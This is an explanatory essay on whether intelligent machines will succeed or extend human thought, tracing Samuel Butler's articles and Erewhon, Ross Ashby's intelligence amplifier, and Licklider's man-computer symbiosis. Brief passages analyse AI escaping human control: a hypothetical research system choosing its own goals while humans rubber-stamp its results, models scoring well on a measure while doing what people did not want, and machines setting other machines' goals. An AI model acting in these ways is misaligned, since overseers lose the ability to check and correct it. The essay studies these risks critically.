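# Will intelligent machines succeed humanity or extend human thought? The futurist and cybernetic arguments

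## What is the difference between a machine that succeeds us and one that extends us?

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some writers on the long-term future of technology have expected intelligent machines to succeed humans as the most capable thinkers on Earth, while others have expected them to remain additions to human thought, much as spectacles are additions to sight. The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) published both positions early in this dispute, in the same provincial newspaper.

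Butler sailed for New Zealand in 1859, farmed sheep in the Canterbury settlement, and read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. He wrote for *The Press*, the newspaper of nearby Christchurch. The posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) contains the two articles relevant here.

### Butler's two articles

Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to the editor on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He first observes that machinery had changed far faster than plants or animals do, advancing from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He then proposes that machines form a new kingdom of life. In his telling, plants developed out of minerals and animals came after plants, so a mechanical kingdom may come after the animal one. He likens human use of machines to natural selection,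 since people keep and copy the designs that serve them and the rest die out. His example is the pocket watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, which may one day make clocks as extinct as the great reptiles.

Engineers were giving machines more power every year, along with the means to regulate themselves. Butler's conclusion depends on his claim that this self-regulating power would become to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". If so, people would become the inferior race, and stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people. He expects this servitude to be comfortable, because machines would look after people for the same reason farmers look after livestock. They would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, at least until machines could reproduce unaided, which he thinks is very remote. He writes that the outcome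 is only a matter of time, and calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, that proves the servitude has already begun.

That last move confuses needing a thing with obeying it. Nobody can live without air, and air governs nobody.

Two years later, back in England, Butler sent *The Press* a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), which the paper printed on 29 July 1865. In it he contradicts "a previous correspondent of this paper", without mentioning that he was that correspondent. He now argues that machines are limbs people have added to themselves, and that it is a mistake to treat them as separate beings and expect them to triumph over mankind. Other animals' limbs changed through accidents they could not control, but humans learned to add limbs on purpose. In Butler's account, an ape that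 carried a stick came, over a very long time, to walk upright. The stick then served as a weapon and a lever, and handling more things gave the mind more to work on. Bees have a high civilisation but almost nothing that could serve as hands, so they never add to their bodies and their way of life hardly changes over the centuries. Butler calls the human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal whose body includes its "extra-corporaneous limbs". His examples include an umbrella, which is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book, which holds a man's memory, and a railway train, which is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

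People also inherit these limbs. Butler describes his contemporaries as children of the plough, the ship and the printing press as much as of their parents, because the tools and institutions around a newborn determine what kind of creature it becomes.

From this Butler concludes that the main varieties of mankind are the rich and the poor, though he also ranks peoples by their tools, in the racial vocabulary of his day. A rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself and go from New Zealand to England when he likes, while a poor man has only his legs and must stay where he is. Butler proposes to measure people by the horsepower they can afford to set in motion, and on that scale the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms yet seen. He partly withdraws this by adding that a man who commands a thousand horses is more highly organised than a man who commands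 one, but may be no better. Butler is partly joking, but if machines are limbs, a society can distribute limbs as unequally as anything else. His inventory of a well-developed gentleman includes spectacles, false teeth, a wig, a carriage, two horses and a coachman, which makes one person another's limb.

Butler's 1865 article does not fully answer his 1863 letter. He had based the letter's case for machine supremacy on devices that regulate themselves, and the article does not return to them. The stick, the spade, the umbrella and the pocket-book it discusses do nothing until somebody picks them up.

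### The two views in *Erewhon*

Butler reworked both articles for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a hidden country that long ago abolished its machinery. The last of its three chapters on machinery, *The Machines*, presents both views. An Erewhonian philosopher argues that machines will supersede humanity and asks his countrymen to destroy three centuries of inventions. One opponent makes a serious reply that repeats Butler's 1865 argument, describing the spade as a lengthened forearm. The philosopher wins, and after years of quarrelling over whether to spare a washerwomen's mangle, the parties agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Civil wars follow that nearly ruin the country. The British mathematician Alan Turing cited the book in 1951 when he wrote about machines taking control.

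The two Erewhonians agree about more than they admit. In the preceding chapter, also headed *The Machines*, the enemy of machinery remarks that a man can see nothing of the moon's mountains until he makes the telescope part of himself. He wants machines destroyed, yet he shares his opponent's view of them as limbs. His opponent, in turn, fears that machines will make the weak equal to the strong, so that competition no longer weeds out feeble bodies and the human body dwindles to a useless remnant. According to a 2014 entry on Butler at Critical Posthumanism, an online reference site in cultural theory, both writers assume people ought to be masters of their machines, while the novel also describes people and machines as making one another. Both sides start from the fact that human life is thoroughly entangled with technology, so that fact cannot decide between them.

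Readers have long asked how much of this Butler meant. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Butler, Samuel* treats the machine chapters as a harsh parody of Darwin that tries to reduce the theory of evolution to absurdity. Butler denied this in print and in a letter to Darwin. The letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, calls the supplanting of humanity an "obviously absurd theory" that he developed for fun, to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make a bad argument. He told Darwin that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparison with the natural world. The letter is good but not conclusive evidence, since reviewers had just accused Samuel Butler of mocking Darwin, whom he revered, so he had good reason to reassure Darwin.

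Scholars disagree about how serious Butler was and what he was satirising. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on Victorian ideas of evolving machines, reports that commentators differ over whether he wanted to support Darwin or criticise him. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls the degree of seriousness moot and takes the satire to be about loose analogy in general, including Darwin's own comparison between nature and the breeder of animals. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, admits that the targets are hard to identify but finds an earnest comment on the Poor Law in the fate of the mangle, a machine that let the poor earn a living and stay out of the workhouse. Ford (2015), reviewing a study by Neill, relays the suggestion that Butler used fiction to accustom the mind to outlandish ideas, in which case he could have been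 joking and still wanted readers to absorb the idea.

The evidence that Butler believed machines were limbs is better than the evidence that he believed they were a new kingdom of life. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalls that the view of machines in his second article led him to the theory of heredity in *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought sound. His memory needs some caution, since he also recalls the second article as following shortly after the first, when it came two years later. But Butler's belief in a view is weak evidence that it is right. "Limb" is an analogy just as "kingdom of life" is, and his 1872 complaint about the "specious misuse of analogy" applies to both.

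### Three tests

In *succession*, machines take over from humans as the leading intelligence, setting goals and making decisions without needing human minds. In *extension*, machines add to what human minds can do, while humans keep setting the goals and judging the results. Neither definition depends on how well a machine performs a given task. The philosopher in Butler's *Erewhon* is impressed by engines that do sums faster and more accurately than any scholar, but such an engine is still an extension if it does only the sums people give it.

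Three questions tell the outcomes apart. Who sets the goals? Who could continue without the other? Whose judgement is final?

The question about goals needs care, because a machine that corrects itself can look as if it wants something. Butler's philosopher in *The Machines* points to the governor of a steam engine, which in its classic form is a pair of weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve; when it slows they drop and the valve opens again. This is *feedback*: using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines *cybernetics*, after the Greek word for a steersman. A simplified governor shows the arithmetic. Let *r* be the speed the engineer wants, *x* the present speed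 and *k* the strength of the correction, so that

next speed = *x* + *k*(*r* − *x*).

Each correction then multiplies the remaining error by (1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, an engine running 8 revolutions a minute too fast is 4 too fast after one correction, then 2, then 1. With *k* above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the engine's speed swings more and more widely. The engineer sets *r* from outside the loop. Butler's self-regulating power is therefore real but compatible with extension, because a machine can skilfully pursue a target that somebody else has picked. Succession would require machines to choose the targets too.

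A car's navigation system is an extension on all three counts. The driver sets the main goal by entering a destination, although the manufacturer has probably decided that the "best" route means the "fastest". The system then compares the car's measured position with the planned route and works out a new route after a missed turn, which is feedback again. It depends on people for its maps, its satellites and the journeys it plans, while the driver could manage with a paper map and some lost time. The driver can also ignore its instructions.

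Software could run an automated research programme, reading the scientific literature, designing experiments, having robots carry them out and writing up the findings. If a team of chemists gives it a question and then judges the result, it is a very powerful extension of those chemists. But if it picks its own questions, by standards nobody gave it, and the chemists approve whatever it recommends because its results have become too difficult for them to check, then it sets the goals and its judgement is final, since their approval is a formality. It still could not continue alone, because it needs people to supply the electricity, replace the robots and manufacture the chips, so by that test it falls short of succession.

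That mixed result is very close to the world of Butler's 1863 letter, where machines rule and people keep them running. The machines have succeeded us in authority but still depend on us, which matters in practice because people who can withhold the fuel have something to bargain with. Human dependence on machines is much less informative, because both sides accept it. The Erewhonian philosopher thinks people would die out within six weeks if they lost all their machines, and Butler, writing in 1865, thinks a race with no tools would not be human at all. The more useful question is therefore whether the machines could carry on without us.

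A person can appear to have the final judgement without having any real authority, as Butler saw. The philosopher in *The Machines* considers an engine driver who can stop the train whenever he pleases. The driver pleases to stop only where other people have told him to, or where something blocks the line, because his employers control his food and warmth. The authority belongs to other people, and the philosopher asks whether they have a will of their own. Butler's narrator leaves out the answer as too obscure to translate, but this is the question that matters most for the research programme. Somebody has to be able to refuse the machine's advice for their own reasons, understand enough to know when to refuse, and be in a position to do so without ruin.

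### Possible, likely and good

Even when the terms are defined, "machines will succeed us" can mean three different things: that succession is possible, that it is likely, or that it would be good. Butler makes all three claims in his 1863 letter without separating them. Within a few paragraphs, he writes that machines could become our successors, that they are bound to, and that they will be free of avarice, shame and sorrow. He also says people will live better under them than they do now, but then declares war on the machines.

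In Atmore's reconstruction, the Erewhonian philosopher argues that machine consciousness is possible by imagining someone watching the Earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball. That spectator would have wrongly said that consciousness could never arise there, so we may be wrong to say the same of machines. Atmore objects that the argument abandons the assumption that nature works the same way at all times. A simpler and perhaps more serious fault is that the philosopher stipulates that his spectator knows no physical science, so the spectator's mistake shows only his ignorance. At most, the story establishes that nobody has ruled out machine minds.

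Judging how likely succession is requires other kinds of evidence, about how fast machines improve, what people gain by building better ones, and what might stop them from doing so. The likelihood also depends on what people choose to do. The philosopher's programme makes sense only if succession is likely without intervention and intervention would probably prevent it. Butler's 1863 letter includes no such condition. He says no philosophic mind can doubt that machines will one day be supreme, and two sentences later urges his readers to prevent it. Timing is a separate question. The Erewhonians who are content to be superseded expect the change to be at least ten thousand years away, and ask whether it is wise to worry about anything so distant.

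These contented Erewhonians also argue that people would benefit from succession because they would eat better and dress more cheaply, and that it would be foolish to turn down a benefit merely because somebody else benefits more. The philosopher answers that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him as much as the thought that even one of his remote ancestors was not human. Butler's first readers knew from Darwin that humans had such ancestors. The comparison leaves the philosopher with an objection based only on pride of species, and he never says what of value would be lost if machines took our place.

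## Can a machine be more intelligent than the people who design it?

One simple reason to doubt that machines could ever succeed humanity is that people design them. If a machine does only what its designer built into it, it can do no more than the designer can. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in early cybernetics, found this argument plausible and set out to refute it in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). Roger Conant reprinted the paper in his 1981 collection of Ashby's writings, in the chapter "Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius".

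Ashby wanted such a machine because he thought people had built a civilisation they did not understand, and its social and economic problems were becoming urgent. Looking for a genius to solve them seemed hopeless, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compares this position with that of the Romans, who might have tried to breed stronger slaves when they needed James Watt's steam engine. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, about 10,000 times what his own muscles supply. Ashby writes that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million (100 multiplied by 10,000). This is best read as a figure of speech, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and multiplying it has no clear meaning.

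### The stoker and the designer

Ashby sets aside what intelligence really is and asks where answers come from, since people have problems and want answers. He first argues that answers are very easy to produce. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols. If each symbol could have been any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to pick one out. A doodling child might write the equation by accident. Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if we count each turn to the left or right as a binary digit, spell it out more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child would just as readily write that the sum is 2, until some mathematical experience made him less productive and more selective. Ashby thinks we wrongly admire geniuses for generating ideas, which anyone can do, when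 their rare skill is rejecting most of them.

Ashby uses *selection* to mean picking an acceptable answer from a set of possibilities. He measures it in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the size of the set, so choosing one of two things is 1 bit and choosing one of eight is 3. An *intelligence amplifier* would make a larger selection than its designer made in specifying it.

His model for this is the stoker in a steam-powered factory. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have said that no machine gives out more work than the man working it puts in. The engineer would have been right about the conservation of energy, yet one man shovelling coal keeps every wheel in the factory turning. The stoker's muscles supply only the energy to lift the coal into the furnace. The burning coal releases far more energy, which raises the steam.

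Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who chooses the rest of the staff. Ashby measures the two stages using the example of a telephone call. He needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, so choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so his 1-bit choice has determined a 15.6-bit selection.

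The example is weaker than it looks. Before Ashby hesitated between Brown and Green, he had already narrowed 50,000 names down to two, a selection of log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits. Choosing between those two adds one bit, for a total of 15.6. The secretary contributes nothing to the choice of plumber, because the name Ashby gives her already singles out one entry. The example does show that the size of a selection depends on the set of alternatives, so two selectors can arrive at the same thing by selections of very different sizes.

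Ashby's more ambitious example applies the machine to society. People name the conditions they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine must then find, among all the ways a society might be organised, one that stays stable under those conditions.

### Selection by equilibrium

Ashby connects two systems so that each affects the other, which lets a machine search without being told where to look. One system, X, has the problem and might be an economy. The other, S, is the solver. The pair can rest only in a state where both are at rest, so each has a veto over the other's resting states. The designer builds S to rest only when a signal from X shows that the desired conditions hold there. Until then, S keeps changing and disturbing X. The designer specifies the conditions and the connections,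 but S rejects one state after another without further input from him.

To meet the possible objection that S can try only the changes its designer gave it, Ashby adds a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube. It keeps disturbing X until the conditions hold, and S then blocks the disturbance.

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes, each with a needle, which acted on one another through feedback. The solver part stopped only when all four needles were stable at the centre. If a bystander reset the connections at random and the needles swung away, the machine switched from one internal setting to another until they came back and stayed. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out beforehand which would succeed. TIME's *The Thinking Machine*, a news report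 on the device, gives the number as 390,625 (25⁴). The reporter cites Ashby's opinion that the homeostat really thought, because it responded by itself to changes in its situation, and remarks that a seesaw or a sunflower does that too.

The homeostat was a modest selector by Ashby's own measure. Choosing one setting out of 300,000 takes about 18 bits of selection, hardly more than looking up a telephone number, and fewer if several settings would work. Specifying the boxes and their wiring must have taken far more than that. The homeostat is good evidence that a machine can find a solution nobody chose for it, but it amplifies selection only if people disturb it many times and it recovers each time.

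Ashby also proves a general theorem that if the states of the system reach a limit, the limit satisfies the designer's conditions. The proof is short, because nothing changes at a limit and S always changes while the conditions are unmet. But the theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. If no possible organisation of society meets all three of Ashby's conditions, his machine will keep disturbing society for ever.

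Ashby was confident that systems settle because he thought nature tends towards equilibrium, a view he also put forward in *Design for a Brain* (1952), his book on how a mechanical nervous system could produce adaptive behaviour. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, considers this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems move through nearly all the states open to them and never settle. Shalizi still sees merit in Ashby's idea, and would like to restate his results in terms of attractors, the patterns of behaviour towards which a system tends, whether or not it comes to rest.

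### The cost of blind search

A machine that is certain to find the answer eventually may still take too long to be useful. One that tried random 13-symbol strings at a billion a second would need about 2⁷³ trials on average to find Ashby's equation, which would take about 300,000 years. Each extra symbol would multiply the time by 50.

Ashby's example is a chess position with ten men on each side and about six moves for each man. He counts 6¹⁰ possible moves at each step and 6⁴⁰ possibilities when each side moves twice. A machine testing a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years to go through them. He appears to have made a mistake, because a player moves only one man at a time. That leaves about 60 choices at each step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the same machine would test in 13 seconds. His general point still holds, because the number of possibilities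 grows exponentially as the players look further ahead. But the slip illustrates his next argument, that a first estimate of the search is usually much too high.

The second half of the 1956 paper gives Ashby's reasons. A solver can search a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams did this when they located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. Searching a model of an economy would also mean that nobody has to live through the failed trials, an advantage Ashby does not mention. Known relations also reduce the number of possibilities. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but only 6 when they are fixed together in a chair.

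Continuity also helps. If a small change to an aircraft's design makes only a small difference to its performance, an engineer can test a few designs and move towards the better ones. Chess lacks this continuity because moving a rook one square can transform a position, so Ashby thought it a misleading test of a mechanical brain. Past experience narrows the search further. Ashby imagined 144 squares, 40 of them acceptable. A searcher who doesn't know where the acceptable squares are needs about 3.6 tries to find one, but a searcher who has learned from experience which kinds of region to leave quickly needs about 2.4.

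By far the largest saving comes from solving a problem in parts. Suppose the answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Trying all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a machine a million million times faster would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at the original speed. This is like opening a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is right, instead of one that gives no feedback until all of them are.

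Whether a problem gives such clicks depends on whether it is *reducible*, Ashby's term for a system that falls into parts that do not all affect one another. Ashby (1956) points out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that people take this property for granted, and that in a world without it, turning a page might change the lights and start the table moving. He believed that social and economic systems were often reducible, at least temporarily, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. His own examples give some reason to doubt his belief. He would ask the solver for the best ratio of coal to oil production, the best annual investment in heavy industry and the best wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers. It is hard to believe that anyone could settle one of these without the other two.

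In theory, 73 tests could be enough to identify the equation, if each ruled out half the remaining possibilities. Ashby imagines searching the visible universe for one particular atom among about 10⁷³. Checking atoms one at a time would take far too long even at a million a second, but repeated halving takes about 243 steps, or just over four minutes at one step a second. However, something has to identify which half contains the atom at every step, and those answers contain all the information the search needs.

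### Where the extra design comes from

In the *Introduction*, Ashby says that whether such a machine really amplifies anything depends on who is asking. An engineer who designs cranes knows that the energy comes from coal or oil, and that the crane driver is like a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. To the man on the quay who needs a locomotive unloaded, the amplification is real. Ashby calls this process supplementation. His law of requisite variety holds roughly that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. Under this law, extra selection can't come from nowhere, but it can come from a second source.

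He uses the example of a thermostat. A water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit decisions in a year. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat makes about 36 times as many bits of selection in a year as went into building it. The additional bits come from the bath, whose temperature determines each correction without the designer having to know it.

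In 1952 Ashby had applied this idea to chess, in a paper listed in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive as "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" According to the introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, its underlying question is whether a machine can show more design than its designer put in. A well-known argument for God's existence relies on the assumption that nothing can. Ashby argued that a machine can if its designer lets it use information from its own experience. The environment then acts as a second designer by correcting the machine after it is built.

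Suppose a chess machine keeps the changes in its play that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses. Leaving draws aside, each result can give it up to one bit of information that its builder did not have, so a million games could give it up to a million bits. The builder doesn't have to be good at chess, but he must know the rules well enough to recognise checkmate. By the time of the 1981 reprint, programs were already outplaying their programmers, and one had beaten the world backgammon champion.

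Mammals had done something similar long before. Genes can hold only a limited amount of design information, so in Ashby's account they specify a brain that learns, and the environment supplies much of the rest. The adult animal can therefore cope with far more than its genes could have provided for directly. This is another apparent counterexample to the claim that a product can never surpass the process that made it.

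But Ashby's comparison with coal is limited, because coal will drive any steam engine, while information is useful only for particular problems. The results of a million chess games, for example, are no use for reducing unemployment. Random noise cannot make up for missing information, since a noisy vacuum tube supplies endless candidates but no indication of which are right. In the conference paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby (1961) writes that people and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of information received and processed. An amplifier can therefore far exceed its designer only where plenty of relevant information is available and the machine can receive it.

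### Is intelligence only selection?

Ashby's conclusion follows easily once he treats intelligence as selection, so a critic may suspect that he has built it into his definition. A sieve that separates ten thousand stones from ten thousand lumps of soil makes twenty thousand one-bit selections, and nobody calls it intelligent. Ashby's answer is that intelligence lies in *appropriate* selection towards a goal. In the 1961 paper he also sets aside any processes peculiar to the living brain as neither intelligent nor stupid. Still, the number of bits does not measure how difficult a selection was or how many kinds of problem the selector can handle, and people usually mean both when they call someone intelligent.

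*Intelligence*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, raises a more specific difficulty. It defines intelligence as requiring both drawing appropriate distinctions and choosing well among the things distinguished, and it credits Ashby mainly with addressing choice. In his equation example, someone had already decided to use 50 symbols and 13 places. The first economist to think of measuring unemployment drew a new distinction rather than choosing from a list of existing measures.

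Ashby could reply that inventing a concept is also a selection, from the larger set of concepts somebody might have invented. That is true, but anything can be described this way, and a larger set makes blind search slower. His ways to speed up the search (models, known relations, separable parts) work only when somebody or something has already described the problem well. So the person who frames a problem contributes much more than the few bits in Ashby's calculation suggest. A machine might also learn to frame problems, but Ashby has not shown how.

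Ashby does not need to show this to refute the argument he started with, that a machine can do no more than its designer. Chess programs do beat the people who wrote them, and his account explains how this is possible without any information appearing from nowhere.

### Who supplies the measure of success?

In every machine that Ashby proposes, a person decides what counts as success. He chose the central position as the target for the homeostat's needles, and somebody would have to choose the acceptable levels of unemployment and crime. Judged by who sets the goals, an intelligence amplifier is an extension of its users, however far it surpasses them at finding answers. Ashby compares the user to a workman with power tools, and the American engineer Douglas Engelbart later applied his idea to computer systems meant to help people think.

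People may be able to keep the final judgement as well, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Even if nobody knows how to organise an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, a statistical office can count the unemployed. But such figures omit most of what people care about. A government could meet the unemployment target by conscripting everyone without a job, and Ashby's three conditions would not exclude that. Norbert Wiener warned about this danger of wrongly specified purposes. To reject a bad answer, people have to recognise what is wrong with it, which will be harder with a machine built to solve problems beyond the human intellect.

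Engineers who train today's large AI models broadly follow Ashby's two stages. They choose a measure of success, such as how well a model predicts the next word or whether a program it writes passes tests. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical settings that no engineer examines one by one. This procedure searches much better than the homeostat did because it calculates which small changes should improve the score, using the continuity that Ashby was counting on. The additional design comes from the texts, the tests and the results of the model's own attempts. But people still choose the measure, and a model can score well on it while doing something they did not want.

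But Ashby's theory does not require a person to supply the criterion. In the *Introduction*, Ashby says that regulators first arose because natural selection favoured them over the long history of the Earth. Some of these regulators then built others with different goals, as when a person makes a thermostat whose goal is a certain temperature. This is harmless because a thermostat cannot change what it regulates. A more capable machine might design other machines and select their goals by standards increasingly remote from any a person had set. By Ashby's measure, a selection of one from 50,000 is 15.6 bits whether a person, a machine or natural selection supplied the criterion.

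## How did Licklider and Engelbart expect computers to improve human thinking?

Ashby's amplifier would search by itself once a person had specified what counts as success. Other writers wanted a machine that people would work with at every step. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, proposed the memex, a desk that would store a person's books, letters and records on microfilm. Its user could link any two items and build a trail of links to follow again later. Bush complained that scientists were producing knowledge at a prodigious rate while their ways of finding the important item dated from the days of square-rigged ships. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) presents the memex as Bush's answer to this overload. The machine would have fetched documents and left nearly all the thinking to the reader.

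### Licklider's working day

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990) had a larger role in mind for the computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he recalls looking for a time-and-motion study of scientific work and finding none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did at work. He soon noticed that the main thing he did was keep records, so he scaled the project back.

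Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable. He then found what he needed in a few seconds.

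If a computer instantly did the preparation that took 85 per cent of Licklider's time, and the other 15 per cent took as long as before, he would finish the same work 1/0.15 = 6.7 times as fast. If it did the preparation ten times as fast, the gain would be 1/(0.15 + 0.085), or about 4.3 times. These rough estimates may be too low, because Licklider admits that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible, and with a computer he might have attempted better ones.

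The estimate may also be too high. Licklider studied only himself, and he says he hopes his hours were not typical. He also assumes that preparation and thought can be cleanly separated. Someone who spends an afternoon reconciling six definitions of noise may learn why the experimenters disagreed, which he would miss if he were just given the converted figures.

### The fig tree and the wasp

Licklider took the name of his proposal, *man-computer symbiosis*, from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the wasp *Blastophaga*, which pollinates it, and the wasp depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. He proposed a similarly close partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work of thinking.

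Licklider's comparison with the fig tree and the wasp only partly fits, because he puts people in charge, while neither the fig nor the wasp controls the other. Scientists in 1960 could also work without computers, though slowly, but computers depended on scientists to give them problems.

Computers at that time solved problems that somebody had already formulated completely. The programmer had to foresee every alternative, and the program stopped if an unforeseen one came up. Licklider wanted the computer to help earlier, while a person was still formulating the problem, by exposing flaws in the reasoning or turning up unexpected consequences. He also wanted it to keep up with events. He imagined a commander who formulated a problem one day, spent the next with a programmer and waited until the following week, when the computer took 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate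 the answer. By the time the commander received 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, which only suggested a tactic to try in simulation, the battle would be over.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set goals, supply motivation, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests the models against data, runs simulations and draws graphs. It also does some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

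Licklider justifies this division of labour by comparing the abilities of people and computers. People are flexible and do many things in parallel, but they are slow and make mistakes. Computers are fast and accurate but perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time. He concedes that generalising about computers is risky because they were improving almost daily, so his division of labour depends on what computers were like in 1960.

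Licklider expected the contributions of human and computer to blend. SAGE, the American air-defence system, already suggested courses of action to its operators. If an officer and a computer each find relevant precedents, and the computer then recommends what the officer was already inclined to do, it is hard to tell how much of the decision was the officer's.

### The missing hardware and the language problem

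Almost none of the necessary equipment existed. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so Licklider wanted *time-sharing*, in which a computer divides its time among many users. He hoped to see networked "thinking centers", each combining a library with a computer, within 10 or 15 years. Storing any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars, so he expected people to keep using books.

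People would also need to find stored information when they only partly remembered its name. Licklider recommended the *trie*, a form of memory devised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. It stores each name one character at a time along a branching path, so names that begin alike share the start of a path. A user who looks for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

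Communication with the machine was a worse problem. Most computers offered only an electric typewriter, while Licklider wanted a surface on which a person and a computer could draw and write to each other. He also took speech recognition seriously, partly because he thought a general could hardly leave his work to learn to type. He thought a useful system would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words and might be ready in five years.

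Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People usually tell one another what to achieve, but they had to tell a computer which steps to take. For example, travellers don't leave Boston for Los Angeles with a complete list of turns. Borrowing from Wiener, Licklider said they keep reducing the distance left to go, which is another example of feedback.

One remedy was to let the user call up ready-made routines by name, and another was to write programs that worked out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. Licklider thought the results so far showed only that the second approach could work in principle, but that its implications were far-reaching. As such programs improved, people would have less to do in the partnership besides choosing the goals.

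In 1962 Licklider went to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, to run a programme that funded computer research. Robert Taylor, in his preface to the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), credits the programme with leading the way to commercial time-sharing in the late 1960s and to networking in the 1970s. Taylor had written a paper with Licklider and was paying tribute to him, so he may give the programme too much credit. He recalls that most computer manufacturers opposed time-sharing as an inefficient use of the machine, but Licklider cared more about using people's time efficiently.

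### The humanly extended machine

Licklider distinguishes symbiosis from what the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man". In North's arrangement, the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machine merely extends an arm or an eye, as Butler's spade does.

The opposite arrangement is a *humanly extended machine*, which results when engineers try to automate a whole process, fall short, and hire people for the remaining tasks. Licklider writes that the men who remain "are there more to help than to be helped". A modern example would be a postal sorting machine that sends a picture of each illegible address to a clerk, who types in the postcode. The postal service still decides what the machine is for, so this is not succession, but the clerk has no part in that decision.

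Licklider's symbiosis is closer to this than he acknowledges. In his division of labour, people also handle very improbable situations and fill in when the computer has no suitable routine, as the clerk does. Unlike the clerk, the scientist also sets the goals and judges the results. A laboratory could take those tasks away from its scientists one at a time, without changing the equipment, until they handled only exceptions.

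### The interim

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 computer was already proving geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and making similar errors. Licklider therefore conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He said he did so to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", so the concession was partly tactical, although the word "other" suggests that he counted himself among them.

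Licklider claimed only that there would be an interim during which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group advising the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range too wide to be much of a forecast. But his argument for building the partnership requires only that the interim be long enough to make the effort worthwhile, and he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

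Licklider makes the same concession about goals. In his summary he says without qualification that people will set them, but in the body of the paper he says they will do so "at least in the early years". He does not say who would set them later. He thus accepts something like the views in both of Butler's articles, but in reverse order, with machines first as added limbs and later, possibly, as successors.

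### Engelbart's trained person

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, wanted to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He set out his proposal in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force's research office, and did not present it as an interim stage. He doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back. Unlike Ashby, who had wanted a machine more intelligent than any genius, he wanted to organise the intelligence that people already had.

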